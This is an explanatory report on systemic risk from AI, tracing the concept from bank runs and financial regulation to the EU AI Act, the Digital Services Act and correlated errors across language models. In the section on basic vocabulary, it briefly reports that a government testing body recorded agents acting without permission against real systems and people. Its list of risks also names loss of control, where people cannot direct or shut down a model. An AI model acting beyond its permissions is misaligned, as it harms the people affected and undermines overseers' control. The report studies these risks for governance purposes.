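# Systemic risks from AI and how multi-stakeholder bodies can identify and track them

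## What systemic risk is and which bodies watch for it

A systemic risk is the risk that a whole system, rather than one of its parts, fails or suffers lasting damage. The harm from a local risk stays within one product, organisation or group of users. Economists developed the idea of systemic risk for banks and financial markets. Lawmakers and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence because many hospitals, banks, newsrooms and government offices rely on the same few AI models, and a fault in one model can reach all of them. Telling systemic from local risks takes knowledge that no single organisation has, and several bodies now try to pool it.

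### A bank run

Banks lend out most of the money that depositors give them. *Systemic Risk* (Schwarcz, 2008) cited an estimate that banks often keep less than five percent of their deposits on hand as cash. This works as long as few depositors want their money on the same day. Once depositors believe that many others are about to withdraw, each does best to withdraw first, even if the bank was sound the day before. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2022* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2022) described how a rumour of mass withdrawals can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

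On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, then the sixteenth largest bank in the United States, announced that it was selling securities and planned to raise capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the day after, according to the Federal Reserve's review. California's bank supervisor closed the bank on 10 March. The Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and directors, and its own supervisors for moving too slowly.

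By Sunday 12 March, state supervisors had closed a second bank, Signature. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits up to $250,000. American law normally requires it to deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its fund least, so larger depositors may lose money. The law makes an exception for systemic risk, and the Treasury Secretary used it that day so that the FDIC could guarantee the larger deposits at both banks. *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains why. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve expected that leaving large deposits without a guarantee would cause more runs and hurt the wider economy. The FDIC estimated that the guarantee accounted for $19.2 billion of the $22.5 billion that the two failures would cost.

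By the Sunday, the concern had shifted from Silicon Valley Bank's own problems to what depositors at other banks would do on Monday. Nobody can check what they would have done without the guarantee, because it removed their reason to run, and GAO did not evaluate the agencies' forecasts. The 1930s give some idea of what could have happened. The number of American banks halved in three years, and many of them failed because of runs. Ben Bernanke, who shared the 2022 Nobel prize in economics, found that bank failures accounted for most of the fall in output.

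### The concept in finance

Systemic risk entered policy through a technical report on how banks settle their debts to one another. Two banks that owe each other many payments can pay only the difference, a practice called netting. Some netting schemes cut the number and value of settlement payments by 80 percent or more. Central banks wanted to know whether netting made the banking system safer, and the Bank for International Settlements addressed the question in its *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes* (1990), usually called the Lamfalussy report after the committee's chairman. The report defined systemic risk as the risk that one institution's failure or inability to pay on time leads to the same in others.

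It found that netting reduces what each bank stands to lose, but could leave the system more fragile even while making every member look safer. If a court refused to enforce the net amounts, banks could face losses many times larger than they had planned for. Schemes with many members could also shift and concentrate risk, so that one failure did more damage to the rest. Members who felt safer might also trade so much more that their exposures returned to the old level.

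Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, define systemic risk as the chance that an entire system breaks down, not just part of it. This is one of the definitions that later writers quote most. They also noticed that economists were using the term for different kinds of events. Some meant a big shock that hits most of the economy at once. Others meant a chain reaction, in which one bank's default brings down the banks that lent to it. Others meant a common shock, in which one bank loses heavily and people also pull their money out of banks that resemble it, even where the banks owe each other nothing.

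In a chain reaction of bank failures, how far the damage spreads depends on whether each bank's losses exceed its capital. Suppose Bank B has capital of 8 and has lent 10 to Bank A. If A fails and repays 60 percent, B loses 4 and survives, so the chain stops. If A repays only 10 percent, B loses 9, which is more than its capital, so B fails too and its own creditors face losses.

People fear the chain reaction most, but Kaufman and Scott found little evidence for it. When Continental Illinois, the seventh largest American bank, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The FDIC protected them all. Congressional staff calculated that without this protection, a loss of ten cents on the dollar would have made none of those banks insolvent, and a loss of sixty cents, more than ten times the actual loss, would have made 27 insolvent. Trouble did spread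 between banks, but almost exclusively to banks with similar investments that had suffered the same shock.

This calls for some caution, because Kaufman and Scott wrote before the 2008 crisis and drew mainly on American banks, and researchers disagree even about why banks failed in the Great Depression. Schwarcz cited one study that attributed between a third and a half of those failures to contagion and chains of unpaid debts, and another that found most of the banks failed because of their own weaknesses. Still, anyone watching a system needs to know which of its parts are similar as well as which are connected. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature fit the common-shock pattern fairly well. GAO found that both had grown fast by relying on uninsured deposits, the kind customers are most likely to withdraw.

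Another widely quoted definition describes an event that sets off "a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets". Some writers on AI, including Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, credit this definition to Schwarcz. He was quoting Kaufman (1996), in *Bank Failures, Systemic Risk, and Bank Regulation*, as one of several definitions he considered inconsistent with each other. Schwarcz's own definition requires a shock to trigger a chain of failures or serious losses that makes borrowing more expensive or more difficult. A series of fund failures does not count if companies can still borrow as before. An ordinary downturn does not count either, even if it hurts every investor.

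Schwarcz also thought that firms would not fix the problem on their own. He compared the financial system to a common pasture on which each herder gains by grazing one more animal. A firm that takes fewer risks bears the full cost itself, while most of the added safety goes to others, so without regulation too few firms will limit their risks.

After the 2008 crisis, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to watch the financial system as a whole. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) defined systemic risk, without requiring a chain of events, as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy, the part that makes goods and provides services. In 2019 the EU reworded the definition so that serious harm to the economy of a single member state also counts. The 2010 preamble names three criteria for judging how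 much a market or institution matters: its size, how closely it connects to others, and how easily others could take over its work if it failed.

Supervisors using the 1990 definition look for links between banks, while those using the 2010 definition start with damage outside finance and consider anything that could lead to it. The same choice arises with AI. The EU's AI Act ties systemic risk to the most capable models, and Hacker and colleagues object that decades of work on finance had looked at how parts interact rather than at the properties of any one part.

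### The basic vocabulary

Most of the terms carry over from finance to AI with little change. A shock is the event that starts the trouble, such as a rumour, a default or a faulty update to an AI model. Exposure is how much someone stands to lose from it, which for a bank is a sum of money. If a hospital drafts discharge letters with an AI model, its exposure might be the number of letters that go wrong before a doctor notices.

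In a shared failure, the same fault appears in many places at once because they depend on the same model, data or supplier. In a cascade, a failure in one part causes failures in others that depend on it. The two need different remedies. If one model gives two hundred hospitals the same wrong dosage, cutting the connections between the hospitals would not help, because none of them got the fault from another. But if one hospital's faulty records flow into a regional database that other clinics rely on, disconnecting that hospital from the database would help.

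Feedback means that an effect strengthens its own cause. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to default in 1998, American officials feared that investors would sell, prices would move against everyone else, and more investors would have to sell. Irreversibility means that the damage remains after the cause has gone. Bank runs are partly reversible, as Kaufman and Scott pointed out, because money can return to a solvent bank once people have worked out which banks were in trouble. Some steps in AI are harder to reverse, such as a company publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), because nobody can recall the copies.

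A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into many products. The developer, which the AI Act calls the "provider", trains the model and makes it available. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools with little human direction, and those actions can cause kinds of harm that a bad answer on a screen cannot. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded nineteen cases, across ten test runs, of agents acting without permission against real systems and people.

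Suppose a developer trains a model, a software company builds it into a tool for sorting emergency patients, and a hospital deploys the tool. The hospital knows what happened to a patient but can't examine the model, and the developer, which can, rarely learns about the patient. If other hospitals have had the same problem, the developer and the hospital may never find out.

### Kinds of body

A multi-stakeholder body is one answer to that problem. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society all have a recognised role in its work, beyond sending comments that it can ignore. This brings together people who hold different pieces of the evidence. However, some of them have an interest in what the body concludes, and it usually has no power to make anyone share evidence they want to withhold.

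A regulator acts under a law and can demand documents from companies and punish them if they refuse. An industry association has companies as its members, so it may hear of a fault early, but those companies decide what it can share with outsiders. Governments make the decisions in an intergovernmental forum, though they may invite others to speak. The members of a scientific panel are chosen for their knowledge and speak for themselves, so the panel's authority depends on whether people believe them.

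Real bodies mix these types. The ESRB brings together the governors of national central banks, the leaders of the European Central Bank, the heads of the EU's financial supervisory authorities and a few outside experts. Under current EU rules, no member of its governing board may hold a post in the financial industry or in a member state's central government. Banks and consumer groups can give evidence through consultations but have no seat. The ESRB cannot issue orders, only warnings and recommendations. Those who receive a recommendation must follow it or justify their inaction, a rule the regulation calls "act or explain". The ESRB is probably the closest existing model for watching a whole system, and it deliberately keeps industry off its board.

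The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) separated the experts from the politics by creating a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus*. They synthesise existing research, according to the resolution as quoted in Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*, while governments meet other stakeholders in the Dialogue. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, called the balance behind such panels fragile. Oweke wrote that governments want assessments that fit political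 realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence for their findings to be trusted.

Few of the bodies that monitor AI have much power to compel action. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions (counting the EU as one) that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings, and the EU was the only jurisdiction in the sample that placed a binding evaluation duty on developers.

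The table lists the main bodies as of late 2026, with the ESRB for comparison. Hardly any are strictly multi-stakeholder. The Global Dialogue comes closest, while the Partnership on AI draws its members mainly from companies, universities and civil society.

| Body | Who sits on it | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (regulator) | European Commission staff | Developers' documents, and the models themselves | Documents, access for evaluation and corrective measures, with fines for refusal |
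| EU Scientific Panel | Independent experts, in post since June 2026 | Public evidence and what the AI Office shares | Nothing itself; it can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk |
| UN Scientific Panel | Forty experts from all UN regions | Mainly existing research | Nothing |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, with other stakeholders taking part | What participants choose to bring | Nothing |
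| OECD (intergovernmental forum) | Member governments, with expert groups | Policies that governments report, and incidents in the news | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government scientists and officials | Models that developers agree to let it test | Nothing |
| Frontier Model Forum (industry association) | Large AI developers | What members share with one another | Nothing beyond what members agree |
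| Partnership on AI | Companies, universities, civil society and media groups | What members choose to share | Nothing |
| ESRB (finance) | Central bankers, supervisors and outside experts | Data from financial supervisors and central banks | A justification from anyone who does not follow its recommendations |

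## Deciding whether an AI risk is systemic or local

The bodies that monitor AI have no common test for systemic risk. The AI Office applies the definition in the EU's AI Act, while officials who supervise online platforms use a list in an older EU law, the Digital Services Act. Researchers have proposed other tests, and a risk can count as systemic under one test but not another. In EU law, the classification determines which companies have to assess the risk and who can make them do it.

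### The definition in the AI Act

The Act defines systemic risk in a single sentence, Article 3(65), which is quoted in full on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A risk has to meet all three conditions in that sentence to count as systemic.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever a developer releases a better model. The condition also excludes specialised systems. A program that only scores loan applications cannot pose a systemic risk in this sense, even if every bank in Europe uses it.

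The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which means from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

Most of the argument is about the words "specific to", for which Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. On a strict reading, the kind of risk has to be new with the most advanced models. Hardly anything would qualify, since older models can already help with disinformation or a cyberattack. On a loose reading, the risk only has to come from something that advanced models can do, such as writing text, even if older models can do it too. Discrimination and false answers would then qualify. On a middle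 reading, the kind of risk can be old, but its level has to be much higher with the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the loose reading, but they conclude that the middle one prevails, because the AI Office's guidelines and the rest of the Act reserve "high-impact capabilities" for things that only advanced models do well.

The middle reading can give odd results. The Act treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose an older model would give attackers a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing €10 billion of damage to a power grid, an expected loss of €10 million a year. If the newest model raises the chance to 1 in 100, the expected loss rises to €100 million a year, and that increase makes the risk specific to the newest model. Now suppose biased hiring software costs rejected applicants €500 million a year, whichever model it runs on. That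 loss is five times as large, but it doesn't count as a systemic risk because the newest model doesn't increase it.

Article 51 sets out which models bring extra duties for their developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page, an online copy of the text, lists two ways a model can qualify. Technical tests can find that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission can decide that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the EU Scientific Panel.

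The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb for the total is six times the number of parameters (weights) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, while training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

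The computing threshold does not depend on how many people use the model. When the Commission decides on individual models, however, it uses a longer list of criteria. The list, as reproduced on Prighter's *Annex XIII* page, includes the number of parameters, the training data, the computation, the kinds of input and output, autonomy, access to tools, and reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, adds that the thresholds themselves could take the number of users into account. Lawmakers evidently considered reach, but mainly as a reason to add a model that the computing threshold had missed.

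It is debatable whether crossing the threshold is enough by itself to classify a model as having systemic risk under the EU AI Act. Hacker and colleagues think the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it, because otherwise even an advanced model with near-perfect safeguards would be classified this way. The text of Article 51 does not include that condition.

The 10²⁵ threshold is also becoming outdated. The definition depends on the best models available, but the threshold is fixed, so as computing gets cheaper, more models cross it without being anywhere near the best. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), tens of models were about to cross it in April 2026, and the Commission had not committed to updating it. The Commission's research arm had already studied both the computing threshold and the use of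 reach as a criterion (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the 2026 priorities but set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left Articles 3(64), 3(65) and 51 unchanged. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act never resolved what systemic risk means and turned the uncertainty into a legal category.

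### Four risks that developers must always assess

The Act's preamble is much broader than its definition of systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, discriminatory content, and chain reactions that could affect "an entire city". It also describes systemic risk as growing with capability and reach.

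A developer can't test a model against a list that long without some idea of where to start. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the code that developers can sign to show that they meet the Act, names four risks that every signatory has to assess:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: a model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
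- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: a model helps someone distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

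CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary that signatories should also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage and the concentration of power. A developer first has to decide whether such a risk is systemic. The Code lists six characteristics that suggest it is: the risk grows with capability, it grows with reach, it moves faster than anyone can respond, it sets off further risks, it is hard to reverse, or a few people can cause disproportionate harm. The risk must still meet the three conditions in Article 3(65), which the Code treats as essential.

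The Code's list of systemic risks narrowed during drafting. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) complained that the first draft covered bias last and narrowly, although researchers had found plenty of it in existing models, and that it left out privacy and sexually abusive content. The final Code mentions all of these, but only as examples, so discrimination is no longer on the main list. According to the European Commission, the AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so critics will have another chance to seek changes by mid-2027.

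The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the word "systemic" differently from the Code. It sorts risks by how they come about. Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation fall under malicious use, and loss of control falls under malfunctions. The systemic category covers effects on labour markets and human autonomy, which build up as people and companies use AI more. It includes none of the Code's four systemic risks. A body that combines evidence from both documents therefore has to record which sense of "systemic" each contributor meant.

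### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted in 2022, covers online platforms and search engines. It has no definition of systemic risk. Article 33 instead picks out the services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and Article 34 gives their operators a list of risks to assess:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination
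- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

The law, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also requires operators to consider how their recommender systems, content moderation and terms of use affect these risks.

Counting users is easier than judging capabilities. WhatsApp came under the rules in January 2026 because its Channels feature had 51.7 million monthly users in the EU, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The rules use this count to determine which companies must look for systemic risks, but they don't define which problems are systemic. Some legal scholars whose work Hacker and colleagues review worry that this leaves the meaning open to political pressure and to bargaining by the platforms.

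A broad list does not guarantee a serious assessment either. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil-society organisations Liberties and EPD, compared platforms' first and second rounds of reports. It found no substantive change in how platforms understood and dealt with risks to elections and civic discourse.

The two laws also cover different kinds of spread. The AI Act's definition concerns faults that pass from a model into other companies' products, while the Digital Services Act concerns harm that passes between users of one service. An AI model falls under the platform rules only if a very large platform or search engine builds it in. X built in the chatbot Grok, which then produced sexual images of people without their consent. Hacker and colleagues treat this as a near-perfect example of a risk that neither the model nor the platform alone would have created on the same scale.

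### Four criteria that do not depend on capability

Hacker and colleagues wanted a test that would work for any model or platform. They compared definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and took four criteria from them.

The first criterion for a systemic risk is scale, meaning that the harm affects a large part of a system. The second is collective harm, which is damage to a group or institution that exceeds the sum of what individuals lose. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 20 percent of them. That makes 2,000 wrongful rejections. If the employers err independently, the chance that all ten reject a given person is about one in ten million, so almost certainly everyone gets through somewhere. If all ten rely on one model that makes the same mistakes, all ten reject the same 200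 people. The number of errors is the same in both cases, but in the second a group of people has lost access to the job market.

The other two criteria are irreversibility and complexity. Harm counts as irreversible if fixing the fault does not undo it, such as when a developer fixes a biased model years after it has shaped people's careers. Complexity means connections that let a failure spread in ways nobody can fully predict. The harm can arise at any of four levels, from a single widely used model to AI inside public institutions.

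The criteria help explain why a risk might matter to a whole system, but they are less useful for separating systemic risks from local ones. Hacker and colleagues set no minimum for any criterion and give no rule for a risk that meets only two or three. They applied the criteria to large-scale discrimination, false information from language models, and environmental damage, and found all three systemic. The examples they called local were isolated errors, such as ChatGPT falsely linking a Norwegian man to the murder of children. Most risks that a monitoring body has to classify will fall between these examples, and two careful people could apply the criteria to them and disagree.

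One of Hacker and colleagues' three objections to the AI Act and its Code is that the Code's main list leaves out fundamental rights, apart from a brief mention under manipulation. Developers may still identify discrimination as a systemic risk by the longer route, but Hacker and colleagues doubt developers will do so reliably.

They object mainly to tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. They cite a study in which GPT-3.5 gave false information 40 percent of the time and the newer GPT-4 29 percent. Both models are now old, but the reasoning still holds. If better models make fewer mistakes, false information is not specific to the best ones, though more people may believe it when a better model writes it. The link also creates what they call a moving target. When a stronger model appears, an older one can drop out of the "most advanced" group even though the same hospitals and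 banks still use it and the danger is unchanged. The fixed computing threshold reduces this problem in practice, because a model that has crossed 10²⁵ operations stays above it.

They also object to the condition that a risk must affect the EU market. If "market" means commerce, harm to human dignity or democratic debate counts as systemic only if someone can show an economic effect. They prefer to read the market as a legal order that includes fundamental rights, and would eventually delete the condition. The Digital Services Act has the same legal basis in the EU treaties and does not include such a condition.

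### The case for a narrow definition

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter take the opposite view. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. They regard the link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the Act's definition. They warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover more than the most advanced models, since estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass it within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest the presumption, and make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier.

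A narrow definition also gives developers risks they can test for. A developer can compare how much a new model and its predecessor help a novice make a pathogen. It is harder to measure how much bias the model will cause in software that other companies have yet to write. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that broader risks would bring developers more uncertainty and costs that are harder to calculate.

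Another argument for the narrow definition is that the gravest risks should come first. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, and nobody could reverse it. The AI Office has limited staff (the chairs wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people), so work on one risk takes time from others. Those who favour the narrow definition can add that other laws deal with the more ordinary harms. For example, Hacker and colleagues use apps that make fake nude images of real people to show that models far from the frontier do serious damage. Under the July 2026 amendments, the European Union banned AI systems made for this purpose, and those without reasonable safeguards against it, however capable the model and without anyone having to establish that the risk was systemic.

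But not every harm has its own law, and the ban came only after the apps had spread. Hacker and colleagues accept that the strictest duties may fall on a few companies, and they would let lawmakers choose those companies by computing power, capability, release date or size. But they object to writing this limit into the definition of systemic risk, because a danger from an older or smaller model would then seem not to be systemic. A regulator that can fine companies needs a limit those companies can identify in advance, but Hacker and colleagues have the better argument for monitoring bodies, which lose little by looking beyond that limit and would miss a good deal if they didn't.

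### Three cases

Suppose a hospital's AI tool for sorting emergency patients rates some heart attacks as minor. Of 30,000 patients a year, 60 wait too long and one dies. This risk is local by every test, but it isn't small. An AI malfunction that leads to a single death is a serious incident under Article 3(49) of the AI Act. The Act also treats emergency triage as a high-risk use with rules of its own, although the July 2026 amendments postponed those rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

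In the second case, many software companies build hiring tools on the same general-purpose model, and the model marks down applicants with foreign-sounding names. Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk under the AI Act. They concede that research is mixed on whether bias grows with model size, and rely partly on the fact that people use and trust the most advanced models more widely. That argument is more about reach than capability, and it fits poorly with the middle reading of "specific to", which they think prevails, because an equally biased older model in the same software would do the same harm. The Digital Services Act helps only if a very large platform such as LinkedIn uses the model to rank candidates.

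The third case is a model that helps attackers find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations. It fits the AI Act's definition and the Code's list better than the other two cases do. But if older models that anyone can download become nearly as good at this, the newest model adds little, and the risk may no longer count as "specific" even though more attackers could cause it. The result under the four criteria depends on the attack. The effects of a blackout can spread to water supplies and hospitals. Most of the damage is reversible if power returns within a day, but it is much harder to reverse if the attackers destroy large transformers.

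| Test | Faulty triage tool in one hospital | One model's bias in many employers' hiring software | AI help with attacks on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(65) | Local | Disputed; fails if older models are equally biased | Systemic, if the most advanced models add much to the risk |
| Code of Practice, four specified risks | Not on the list | Not on the list, but discrimination is among the examples to consider | On the list, as cyber offence |
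| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Outside the law | Systemic only where a very large platform uses the model | Mostly outside the law, unless a very large platform plays a part |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunction | Unclear; its labour-market category concerns jobs and wages more than bias | Malicious use |
| Four criteria of Hacker and colleagues | Local | Systemic | Systemic if the damage spreads and lasts |
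| Failure or lasting damage of a whole system | Local | Systemic if the same people lose access to work across the market | Systemic if essential services fail together |

### Questions for sorting a risk

A body that receives a report of an AI fault can work through the questions below in order. The first five are about the risk and the last two about the law.

1. Which system could fail, and what does it do for people? "Emergency care in this region" is a usable answer. "Society" is too vague, because nobody could tell whether it had failed.
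2. How much of that system relies on the same model, data or supplier? If one hospital in forty uses the triage tool, the share is 2.5 percent, and if thirty do, it is 75 percent. Often nobody knows. The body should then write "unknown" and find out, since the easiest mistake is to assume that the one hospital that reported a fault is the only one that has it.
3. If the organisation that found the fault switches the tool off, does the harm stop? If it continues elsewhere, the body is looking at a shared failure or a cascade.
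4. Do people lose something together that they would not lose one by one, such as access to a whole job market or a reason to trust medical records?
5. How long would repair take once someone had corrected the fault? A risk is systemic if the system named at the start would stop doing its job, or do it badly for a long time. A large number of separate, repairable errors can be serious without meeting that standard.
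6. Would an older or smaller model do the same harm? This has no bearing on whether a whole system is in danger, but it may decide whether the AI Act's definition applies.
7. Who can act on it? A risk specific to the most advanced models belongs with the AI Office, and one that spreads through a very large platform belongs with the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act. Biased hiring software on an older model may belong with neither, and the body then has to look for an employment or equality regulator, sometimes in several countries at once.

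## Tracing how a local AI failure spreads

When a fault may reach beyond the organisation that reported it, a monitoring body has to find out how it could spread. Hacker and colleagues, who proposed the four criteria for systemic risk, also describe four levels at which AI can create it. At the first and simplest level, many organisations rely on one model. At the second, several models fail together because they are alike or interact. At the third, a model is part of a large online platform that spreads its output. At the fourth, a model is part of an institution, such as a bank or a police force, that acts on its output.

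A multi-stakeholder body needs records from different organizations depending on the level at which it traces a failure. A developer's customer list may be enough to trace a fault in one model. Tracing a harmful image across a platform also requires data on who saw it and what they did next, which the developer may not have.

### One model in many organisations

If 100 organisations use AI for the same job and each has a 1 percent chance of a failure on any given day, the expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1 a day. That average is the same whether they use 100 unrelated models or all depend on one, so nobody can detect a shared dependence from it.

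The chance that 20 or more of the 100 organisations fail on the same day depends heavily on whether their failures are linked. If the failures are independent, the chance is about 2.5 in 10²⁰, or once in roughly 100 million billion years. If all 100 always fail together, it is 1 percent, or three or four days a year.

On most days, though, the shared model looks safer. At least one organisation is in trouble on 63 percent of days when failures are independent, compared with 1 percent when they are fully shared. A body that watches a fully shared model for three months has a 40 percent chance of seeing no trouble, so a quiet quarter is weak evidence that a widely used model is safe.

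Real cases mostly fall between these extremes. The correlation between two organisations' failures, r, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. With n organisations that each have a chance p of failing, the variance of the daily number of failures is

np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)r]

Each organisation contributes p(1−p) to the variance, plus r times that amount for each of the n−1 other organisations. Dividing n by the expression in square brackets gives the number of independent organisations that would provide the same diversity.

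| Correlation r | Variance of daily failures | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10.8 | 3.3 | 9 |
| 1 | 99 | 9.9 | 1 |

Even a weak correlation removes most of the protection. At r = 0.1, two organisations picked at random would seem almost unrelated, but the hundred together are only as diverse as about nine independent ones.

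The variance still doesn't determine how bad the worst day can be. Suppose ten suppliers serve ten organisations each, and each supplier independently has a 1 percent chance per day of failing and stopping all its customers. The average correlation between organisations is 0.09. It is also 0.09 if the organisations fail separately except for a cloud outage that stops all 100 about once in three years, provided each still fails on 1 percent of days overall. But all 100 fail together about once in 10²⁰ days in the first arrangement and about once in three years in the second. More generally, Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that with three or more models, no statistic calculated from pairs can determine how often all of them fail at once, so a body has to count the joint failures themselves.

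### Whether different models fail alike

An obvious precaution is for organisations to use different models. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

Researchers call reliance on a single algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after fields planted with one crop that a single disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can do harm even when the algorithm doesn't fail. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person, and each can rank candidates with its own recruiters or with a shared, more accurate algorithm. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other chooses. Yet the two can make worse hires overall than if both had used recruiters, because the firm that hires second takes the runner-up from the same list instead of using an independent ranking.

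*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines "outcome homogenisation" as the tendency of the same individuals or groups to get a bad result from every decision-maker. It measures this by dividing the observed rate of such outcomes by the rate expected if decision-makers' errors were independent. If three employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of applicants, independent errors would lead all three to reject the same 0.8 percent. If all three in fact wrongly reject the same 4 percent, the ratio is 5. In tests on three datasets, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how developers had adapted it to each task.

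*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of large language models on two public leaderboards, 71 on HELM and 349 on Hugging Face. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that two good models would not seem alike just because both were right. On HELM, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

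Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm instead chose using a language model picked at random from a pool of 20, around 20 percent got no interview. The researchers acknowledge that some of these applicants may have been poor candidates.

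Several measurements from 2026 support this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, counting the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

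Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones share the problem. Chen tested 67, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems. All of them failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, while estimates based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.1 to 2.3 percent. With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be 3 to 8 percent. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered correctly. But when Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, every model failed on the same 10. Multiple-choice tests give each model a chance to guess correctly, so they may understate how often models would fail together when drafting a letter or a diagnosis.

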